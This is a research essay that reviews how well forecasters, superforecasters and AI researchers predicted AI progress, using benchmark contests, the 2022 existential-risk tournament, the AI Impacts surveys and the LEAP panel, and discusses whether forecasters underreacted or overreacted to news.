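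A commenter on Steinhardt's post, who admitted to having the benefit of hindsight, argued that forecasters should have used a wide distribution because researchers had tried so few methods on MATH. On LAMBADA, an earlier language benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the first paper. Last-minute papers seem rare, though, since Prieto found nothing similar behind the biggest misses in the Metaculus tournament.

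### The second year

Steinhardt published his own forecasts on 17 July 2022, about two weeks after learning how badly the first set had done. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares his forecasts for June 2023 with the actual results. The MATH record was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his distribution, so he had given a 59% chance to a higher score. The MMLU record was 86.4%, at the 66th percentile. Metaculus users had made similar forecasts, and Steinhardt thought they did slightly better.

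Progress remained fast in the second year, but the record on MATH rose by only about 19 points, compared with 43 in the first. Someone who expected another 43-point gain would have predicted about 94%, while someone who treated Minerva as a one-off and expected a gain of six points, as originally forecast for the first year, would have predicted about 56%. The actual result was between the two. This supports drawing a narrow conclusion from the 2022 surprise, that progress on the same tests would remain much faster than people had expected in 2021.

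Steinhardt had also written down where he expected the gains to come from, so he could check his reasoning as well as his forecasts. On MMLU, he correctly expected most of the gain to come from larger general-purpose models. The MATH record came from OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which adapted GPT-4 to mathematics. Steinhardt had identified most of the causes of that improvement, but he forgot that larger models usually also train on more data, which would have made his forecast too low. He also forgot that a new system could be worse than its predecessor in some respects, which would have made the forecast too high. For example, GPT-4's additional training used only 1.5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, compared with 26 billion for Minerva.

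The contest rules also affected the score. The same OpenAI paper had a method of choosing among answers that added about ten points, but the method didn't count because the researchers had trained it on data the rules excluded. A version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% shortly after the deadline. Hendrycks's group had designed the test for models without calculators, and one commenter argued that code makes many competition problems much easier because a program can try a thousand possibilities.

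Forecasters on Hypermind did worse the second time, at least on MMLU. Their forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, almost a month after Steinhardt published his. When he posted, their median forecast for June 2023 was only 72.5%, although he calculated that combining the best results of two existing models would already give 74.2%. He pointed this out publicly, but the eventual score was still far outside their final distribution. They did better on MATH, where their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's and still included the result.

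Two good forecasts can't establish that someone is well calibrated. A calibrated forecaster has a one-in-four chance of seeing two independent results both fall in the middle half of the predicted range, as Steinhardt's did. For the overconfident Metaculus users in Dillon's sample, whose middle half contained only two of 16 results, the chance would have been about one in 64. This favors Steinhardt, but GPT-4 set both of the 2023 records, so they are less informative than two independent results. Sarma and colleagues write that machine learning researchers had improved their calibration by the second year. The evidence for this is mostly Steinhardt's two forecasts and a few from a larger tournament held in 2022.

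Planned Obsolescence also credits researchers with improving on these benchmarks, but argues that many still failed to foresee what ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do outside them. Some of its evidence is testimony. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, for example, said in 2023 that he had once expected anything like a human mind to take hundreds of years. Such recollections show that people felt surprised, but the tournament is better evidence because its participants recorded their probabilities in advance.

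### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. They made forecasts, explained them to one another and could then revise them. The institute offered payments for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. Participants made their last changes on 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

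The tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
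| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups had expected slower progress. The three benchmark scores did not badly surprise the experts, since outcomes with a chance of about one in four or five happen often. The Olympiad result clearly surprised both groups.

The Olympiad forecast helps show how much Minerva's results changed expectations beyond MATH. Shortly after Minerva appeared, a commenter on Steinhardt's post noted that Metaculus's date for an Olympiad gold medal had hardly moved. A larger revision would have been more accurate, since the gold-level result came only three years after Minerva. Still, forecasters had reason to be cautious, because Olympiad problems are harder than most MATH problems and require full proofs, while MATH checks only the final answer.

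Participants also seem to have underestimated spending on AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote with the institute, gives median forecasts of $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Epoch expected spending to grow by between 34% and 91% a year. Even the lower rate would take it from $60 million in 2023 to about $465 million by 2030, far above the $100 million to $180 million that participants forecast. However, Epoch made its estimates the year after the participants made theirs, using research they could not have seen, and its question was slightly different.

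To explain why they expected so little growth, some participants wrote that training costs had been stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others expected technology companies to cut their budgets, or thought that AI developers would run short of text to train on. The participants gave a lot of weight to a recent pause in spending, which suggests that people can overreact to a quiet period as well as to a surprise. A commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post noted that the experts had begun with much higher forecasts for training costs than the superforecasters but lowered them after discussion, so persuasion seems to have made the experts' forecasts less accurate on this question.

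### Did the forecasters underreact?

By October 2022 the participants could have known about the surprise in Steinhardt's contest, and some did. One explanation from the tournament describes the difference between the forecast of 12.7% on MATH and the actual score of 50.3% as "a warning to not underestimate future progress". Superforecasters still gave low probabilities to the progress that followed. This looks like underreaction, where people revise their forecasts too little in response to news.

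The change in superforecasters' MATH forecasts is also consistent with underreaction. In the first stage of the tournament, they put their 95th percentile for 2024 at 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. They later raised their forecasts, and the result was still higher than they expected. Under Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, an upward revision followed by an even higher result counts as underreaction.

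But the first-stage forecasts may have been low because many superforecasters had not heard about Minerva, which appeared close to the deadline for that stage. Some may also have run out of time. Forecasters who hadn't heard the news weren't giving it too little weight, but the group's average forecast would still have been slow to respond, just as the average economic forecast is slow when only some forecasters have seen a piece of news.

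The later error is also hard to interpret because the participants made their forecasts before the release of GPT-4 and the models that followed it. A forecaster could have used everything known in October 2022 and still forecast too low, because later developments were better than anyone had reason to expect. To show underreaction, we need evidence that the news available at the time justified a higher forecast.

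Other people's forecasts provide some evidence about whether the tournament's forecasters underreacted. Steinhardt and Metaculus users made good predictions for 2023 with roughly the same information as the tournament's forecasters, or less. Steinhardt's median forecast for the 2024 MATH score was 80.7%. The tournament experts' median was 80%, so they had apparently reacted about as much as he had, but they were more confident, with a 95th percentile of 95% compared with his 97.5%. The superforecasters' final forecasts were lower than the experts', so underreaction is a more plausible explanation for the superforecasters' errors than for the experts'.

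By August 2023, Metaculus users thought the superforecasters had probably been too cautious. They gave a 25% chance that the 2024 score on MATH would be above the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. If they had agreed with the superforecasters, both figures would have been 5%. They gave a 15% chance that the MATH score would be above the experts' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance for MMLU. Metaculus users had an extra year of news by then, including GPT-4, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the earlier forecasters underreacted or were unlucky.

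The four AI outcomes are also closely connected. If they had been independent, the chance of all four happening would have been the product of their probabilities, about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 on the experts'. At the other extreme, if the Olympiad result, the least likely of the four, had guaranteed the other three, the chance of all four would have been the same as the chance of that result alone, which was 2.3% (about 1 in 43) for the superforecasters and 8.6% (about 1 in 12) for the experts.

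The truth is probably nearer the second extreme, because better general-purpose language models raise scores on many tests at once. Minerva also raised the best published score on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU from 54.9% to 75%. Even if the four outcomes count as one, a 1-in-43 event is fairly good evidence that the superforecasters underestimated the pace of progress. A 1-in-12 event is much weaker evidence about the experts, especially since the institute chose these four results from 38 questions because they were striking.

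The experts may have expected fast AI progress all along, without learning any more from the June results than the superforecasters did. According to the full report, as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of this movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, worry about advanced AI. Another commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who finished were an unusual group.

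Participants could also have revised too little because they lacked time. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten the details. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did little to bring the two sides closer on long-term threats. People with 172 questions to consider may miss important news about one of them, even if they would have used it well.

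### Slower progress in other fields

The same participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual price was $7.50. The superforecasters also predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was about 0.01 million.

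The participants were therefore not pessimistic about technology in general. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Anyone who responded to Minerva by expecting faster progress everywhere would have made their climate forecasts worse. In Steinhardt's contest, too, image recognition under adversarial attack improved more slowly than forecasters expected in the same year that mathematics scores jumped.

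Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that continued the recent trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still no better than continuing the trend.

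The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including those from AI, so the more accurate participants did not tend to give higher or lower estimates than the others. More questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

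## Expert surveys before and after ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, too late for the tournament's participants to respond to it. AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers nearly the same questions in 2016, in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060, and in the 2023 survey they moved that date up to 2047.

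### The questions

For the first two surveys, AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) received 738 replies from about 4,271 researchers contacted, a response rate of 17%. It closed on 3 August, almost four months before ChatGPT appeared. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts added authors from three more conferences and a journal, offered participants $50 each, and received 2,778 replies, from 15% of those it reached. That survey closed on 24 October 2023, nearly 11 months after ChatGPT's release and seven months after GPT-4's.

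Each researcher answered a random selection of the questions. Some gave forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others gave forecasts for the full automation of labor, when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions are about what machines could do, whether or not anyone uses them.

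AI Impacts also asked each question in two forms. Half the researchers received probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40, and estimated the probability of HLMI within each. AI Impacts then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The median date is the year when this average curve reaches 50%.

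### Thirteen years in about fourteen months

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, compare the results of the three surveys:

| Forecast | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Full automation of labor, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
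| Full automation of labor, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |

AlphaZero, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2 appeared between the first two surveys. Yet the median date for HLMI moved by only one year, and the date for full automation moved later by 26 years. AI Impacts at first described the HLMI forecast as about eight years shorter because the expected wait had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. In the roughly 14 months between the second and third surveys, the date for HLMI moved earlier by 13 years and the date for full automation by 48 years.

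The 10% dates moved less. In 2016, researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. In 2022 they put that date at 2029, which is reasonable after six years without HLMI, and in 2023 they put it at 2027. So even in 2023, they collectively thought HLMI might arrive within a few years but probably wouldn't.

### Two similar questions, 69 years apart

In 2023, the median dates for HLMI and full automation were 69 years apart, although the two questions describe almost the same thing. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) had already found this inconsistency. Its respondents even expected HLMI in 40 years but the automation of their own occupation, AI research, in 50.

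Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives the median answers from 2023 before any curve-fitting:

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

The HLMI forecasts also depended on the form of the question. When Grace and colleagues combined the answers to each form separately, the 50% point was 17 years away for researchers asked to estimate years and 34 years away for those asked to estimate probabilities.

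Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the larger gap. Before giving a date for full automation, researchers had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a difficult case may have made them expect the whole process to take longer. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that seems unlikely to explain a gap of 69 years.

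So 2047 is only one of two very different answers from the same group of researchers. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey and found that seven gave at least one of the dates. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. Adamczewski recommends combining the two questions, which produces a median of 2073, but that median doesn't show how much the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them gave less than a 1% chance that machines would be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%.

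The change between surveys is more reliable than any single date because the wording stayed nearly the same. If a question makes everyone's answer 30 years too late in both surveys, the difference between the surveys is still correct. The results for the two questions are also closer when compared by change than by date. The expected wait fell by about 35% for both, from about 37 years to 24 for HLMI and from 142 years to 93 for full automation.

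### Which tasks moved

AI Impacts also collected forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school history essay. It counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get an AI to do it within a year. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 had their forecast dates move earlier and 11 had them move later. The dates moved only one year earlier on average, but because the second survey came a year after the first, the expected wait fell by about two years.

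This is closer to the HLMI shift than it looks, because researchers thought most of the tasks were less than ten years away. A 35% cut would take about three years off a task that was eight years away. But the changes varied a lot between tasks. Grace and colleagues tested them using the researchers who had estimated years, with these results for some of the tasks and occupations:

| Task or occupation | Fall in expected wait, 2022 to 2023 |
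|---|---|
| AI researcher | 21.8 years |
| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 years |
| Answering factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 years |
| Beating the fastest runners over 5 km with a two-legged robot | 3.5 years |
| Transcribing accented speech in a noisy place | 2.7 years |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 years |
| Proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals | None (rose 0.1) |
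| Truck driver | None (rose 0.1) |
| Assembling any Lego set | None (rose 0.4) |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | None (rose 3.5) |

Seven of the 32 tasks had statistically significant falls at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce one or two significant changes. Five of the seven involved language or speech. The other two were the robot race and making a realistic video of a scene from a new angle. Many of the individual estimates are imprecise. For theorem proving, the data are consistent with anything from a seven-year fall to a seven-year rise.

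For most tasks, researchers seem to have drawn the narrow inference. After seeing a large advance in language AI, they expected language tasks to be automated sooner, but they barely changed their forecasts for truck driving, Lego assembly and laundry. Their HLMI forecast is harder to explain this way, because HLMI has to do all of these things. Perhaps they thought better general-purpose models would eventually help with every task, even if robots took more than a few years to benefit. They also expected machines to replace AI researchers much sooner than before, which could speed up work on the remaining tasks. But their median answers on whether AI would greatly accelerate technological progress were the same in both surveys.

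The experts surveyed in 2023 did not expect mathematics to be among the next fields AI would master. They thought AI would write a bestseller about 20 years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems or solve a long-standing open problem.

### How accurate the task forecasts were

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), a post by a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, checks the survey's short-term forecasts for 32 tasks. The researcher judged that ten of the tasks had become feasible by February 2023. The forecasts had implied about nine, so the experts had expected about the right amount of progress overall.

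They were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. They had given eight tasks at least an even chance by then, and AI had done four of them:

| Chance given in 2016 | AI had done it by February 2023 | AI had not |
|---|---|---|
| At least even | Winning at poker, sorting long lists, grouping unfamiliar images, answering simple factual questions | Beating the best StarCraft players, winning at Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
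| Less than even | Writing simple Python code, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, explaining moves in a game, transcribing speech, making video from a new angle | 18 others, including assembling Lego and writing a bestseller |

All four overdue tasks were in games or robotics, while most of the six early ones involved language or programming. This is evidence against the broad inference, because progress was faster than expected in some areas and slower in others over the same few years.

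The researcher at Rethink Priorities gave the forecasts a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have worsened to 0.26 if every expected wait had been 1.5 times as long, and to 0.29 if every wait had been divided by 1.5. This supports the experts' view of the overall pace. The evidence that they could distinguish between tasks is much weaker, because giving all 32 the same 28% chance, which also implies nine successes, would have scored 0.22. However, the scoring method was somewhat harsh because it rounded most probabilities down, so a task with a true forecast of 45% counted as 10%.

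Some of the verdicts were also debatable. The researcher changed two of them after publication, which worsened the score from 0.19 to 0.21. The high-school essay counted as a failure, even though ChatGPT was already available. A history teacher marked one of ChatGPT's essays at the researcher's request and gave it five out of nine, a solid pass but not a high grade. The researcher later thought GPT-4 met the standard.

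The 2022 forecasts look worse for language. Researchers that summer expected several language tasks to take years, but ChatGPT could do some of them within months. Their median forecast for when AI could answer open-ended questions was roughly three years away. In 2016 it had been ten years away, so six years of progress in language models had moved the predicted date only from 2026 to about 2025. A reader of the survey data also complained that respondents gave future dates for at least one task that AI could already do.

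Some respondents may have interpreted the tasks strictly. The question-answering task requires an AI to do better than an expert with internet access, and the essay has to get high grades and pass plagiarism detectors. Others may not have followed recent work outside their own area. Either way, a group can correctly predict how many tasks AI will master in six years and still be badly wrong about one field over the next six months.

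### What caused the shift

The conferences added to the 2023 survey explain very little of the shift in forecasts. Researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those from the added conferences gave HLMI dates about three months apart. For full automation, the difference was about six years, compared with the 48-year shift between surveys.

Changes in who replied are also unlikely to explain it. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest. Even if their share of the respondents had risen by 20 percentage points, the average would have moved by only about two years. Following the same people over time would be a better check, but Grace and colleagues compared two groups of respondents, one from 2022 and one from 2023. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022) did recontact people from the 2016 survey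 in late 2019, but they changed the definition of HLMI, so their dates are hard to compare with those from the other surveys.

Critics have also questioned whether respondents are typical. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like these may attract researchers optimistic about the field. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, responded to such criticisms in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, pointing out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", that 95% of those who started the 2023 survey finished it, and that only about 10% had given a great deal of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts also looked up samples of people who had and had not replied. Researchers in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied, and people in Asia replied at 84% of the average rate.

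Most of the *FAQ* defends the survey's results about the risk of human extinction, but the same points apply to the predicted dates. A constant bias can't produce a shift, so bias in who replied could explain the 13-year shift only if different kinds of people replied in 2023 than in 2022. Grace accepts that experts' predictions are often inconsistent and unreliable, and lists this among the survey's most serious weaknesses.

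AI Impacts changed the order of some questions but hardly changed their wording, so wording is unlikely to have caused the shift. The shift also did not come from a different mix of the two forms of the HLMI question, because the expected wait fell by 12.5 years (95% confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) among researchers who had estimated years.

The shift therefore probably reflects a real change of opinion among researchers, but the surveys can't show what changed their minds. ChatGPT and GPT-4 both appeared between the two surveys, and AI Impacts ran no survey in the three and a half months between the two releases. GPT-4 was the larger technical advance on several tests, including MATH and MMLU. ChatGPT's main effect may have been to let researchers try for themselves what similar models could already do.

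Part of the shift in 2023 may have been a delayed response to work that many researchers had not yet taken in when they answered the 2022 survey. PaLM, which had already moved Metaculus forecasts for general AI, came out two months before that survey opened, and Minerva's mathematics results came out while researchers were answering it.

Public attention could also have moved the forecasts. In 2023, prominent researchers signed two widely publicized letters about the dangers of AI, and governments began to discuss regulation. Growing alarm alone would not explain the survey answers, because the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, fell from 48% to 38%. But publicity could still have made HLMI seem closer without making it seem more dangerous.

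Researchers' views of progress in their own areas changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share who thought progress had been faster in the second half of their time in their area than in the first was 67% in 2016, 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The question covers a whole career, so one fast year might not change many answers. Still, the results suggest that many researchers revised their HLMI forecasts mainly because of what they had seen or heard about language models, not because their own work had suddenly sped up.

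### Whether 13 years was the right amount

A change of opinion doesn't show that experts updated by the right amount. Changes to a sound forecast should average out to zero, so the large shift in 2023 means either that the year's news was far better than researchers had reason to expect, or that their 2022 forecasts left out things they could have known. The HLMI date barely changed from 2016 to 2022, and the forecasts for language tasks were poor, which is some evidence for the second explanation.

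How large the shift should have been depends on how closely language ability is connected to everything else that HLMI requires. The 2022 forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance within about seven years and a 50% chance within about 37. If the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, its standard deviation is about 1.3. Suppose that ChatGPT and GPT-4 amounted to capable language AI arriving two standard deviations early. The earlier formula for linked milestones then gives these results, ignoring the time between the surveys:

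| Correlation between language AI and HLMI | New median wait for HLMI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 37 years |
| 0.17 | 24 years |
| 0.5 | 10 years |

The actual shift matches a correlation of about 0.17. The average curve is wider than most individuals' forecasts because it includes their disagreements. For a person with a standard deviation of 0.8, the same percentage cut would imply a correlation of about 0.27. On either figure, researchers treated language AI as only loosely connected to HLMI. Someone who thinks general-purpose language models are the main route to HLMI should have shortened their forecast much more, while someone who expects slow progress in robotics to delay HLMI might have shortened it less.

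The revised forecast can't be checked against the outcome because HLMI hasn't arrived, but another shift to earlier dates without much new progress would suggest underreaction. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, and in October 2025 Grace wrote that its results were "coming soon". In April 2026 Sarma and colleagues were still citing the 2023 figures. According to Grace and colleagues, Metaculus users' median date for general AI kept getting earlier, moving from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, but AI also made a great deal of progress in those two years.

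## Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Many forecasts for 2025 can now be checked, although it is too early to check the researchers' predicted dates for HLMI. At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains developments in AI, invited people to predict benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion a year ahead.

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey, which ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 respondents. The respondents weren't typical of AI researchers, and most heard about the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, while the median forecast in AI Impacts' 2023 survey was 2047, though AI Digest's definition covered only cognitive tasks. Three-quarters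 gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

| Question | Level when the survey ran | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55%, or 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
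| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, or 24% with o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. These ranges were fairly well calibrated on the five benchmarks, where between 70% and 87% of them contained the result, but only 58% of the revenue ranges did.

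Outdated starting figures explain part of the two largest errors. AI Digest told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1 model. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, which would have produced a forecast of 72% from the correct figure and halved the error. The starting revenue figure included an OpenAI number from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion, far below the result.

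Respondents also predicted how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium and a 65% chance of the same for autonomy, and both happened. They gave only a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high. Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave that question unresolved, but the organizers eventually decided that the rating had risen. This took some judgment because OpenAI changed its rating system in April 2025.

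In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, Eli Lifland writes that the accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for HLMI in 2030, the respondents' median date. But respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 predicted the benchmarks slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be due to chance. Someone can also predict next year's test scores correctly and still be wrong about what they mean for HLMI. The results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's HLMI forecasts.

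### What forecasters did after o3

OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, while the survey was open. It reportedly scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Before the announcement, the median forecast for the end of 2025 had been roughly 10%, so o3 passed it a year early. The median forecast among people who answered after the announcement was roughly 50%.

The result was 40.7%, close to the overall median forecast of 40%. But that median combined a group whose forecasts were about 30 points too low with a group whose forecasts were about 10 points too high. Reacting to o3 raised forecasts by about 40 points and made them much more accurate, although a rise of 30 points would have been better. By Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, the excess is a sign of overreaction.

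This is only a mild sign of overreaction. Different people answered before and after the announcement, so no individual is known to have revised their forecast too far. Also, the 24% came from OpenAI's own testing, while Epoch AI, whose tests determined the final result, got at most 18.7% from o3. That difference of about five points could account for half of the later group's error. The Epoch AI researcher who analyzed the survey admits to a larger overreaction. In May 2025, the researcher expected the score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

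The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also too high, but the comparison with o3 is less clear. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 used the best of five attempts at each problem, while AI Digest counted only single attempts. The single-attempt record rose from 55% to 62% in December 2024 and by another 19 points in 2025. That 2025 gain was larger than the 16 points between o3's reported score and the median forecast. Respondents may have expected about the right amount of progress but overshot because they started from 71.7%.

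FrontierMath scores kept rising after the jump, from 24% to 40.7% in a year, but they did not jump as fast again. Scores for hacking and computer use rose more than forecasters expected. Models that do well on one of the five benchmarks tend to do well on the others, which supports a narrow inference from o3 to similar tests. The survey included no physical tasks, so it can't show whether o3 was a sign of faster progress in areas such as robotics. Public concern about technology barely changed, although respondents had expected it to more than quadruple.

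AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes AI forecasts, ran a similar survey for 2026. It covered benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work, and closed on 25 January. Those forecasts run to the end of December, but some other forecasts for 2026 were out of date within months.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025. It plans to question the same people regularly for three years. The panel began with about 1,400 members of the public, 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the AI industry. Its questions range from driverless taxis to whether AI will help solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics.

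Some early forecasts were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports predictions for LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, about five years earlier than expected. The problems change over time, so later scores could be lower.

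The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute repeated a question from the first wave about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panelists spread their probabilities over a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards are a "technology of the decade" (level 7), electricity is a "technology of the century" (level 8) and agriculture is a "technology of the millennium" (level 9).

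| Group | Average level, summer 2025 | Average level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The institute compared the answers of people who took part in both waves, so a change in who replied can't explain the rise, though it might explain the shift in AI Impacts' surveys. Superforecasters moved about twice as far as experts and ended close to them. About 74% of panelists stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, and 15% went up by more than that. The other 11% went down by more than one level, so after nine months of the same news, a substantial minority had come to expect a smaller effect from AI.

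The panel also forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century. The institute first asked for the chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it does. The median answers were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Someone who held all these median views would put the overall chance at 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI would become more likely than not in the late 2050s.

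LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work, which should make AGI easier to reach than HLMI, yet the experts' date is later than the HLMI date in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The later date doesn't mean that experts have become more cautious, because the institute chose its panel differently and asked about a verdict by the panel, which might come some years after the system is built.

### A vote share reported as a probability

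Critics of LEAP's first report pointed out in November 2025 that a question about a future panel's verdict is easy to misread. The institute had described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In that scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, develops new cures for cancer and does years of research in days or weeks.

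The institute had actually asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. This is a forecast of a vote share, which can differ greatly from the probability of the scenario. Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The share they expect is 0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 15%, or 22.5%. They would give almost the same answer as the average expert, even though they think rapid progress is less than half as likely as the report implied.

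Some panelists may have answered with their own probability anyway, and one superforecaster said they had done so themselves. The results therefore mix answers to two questions. The institute accepted the criticism and changed its wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

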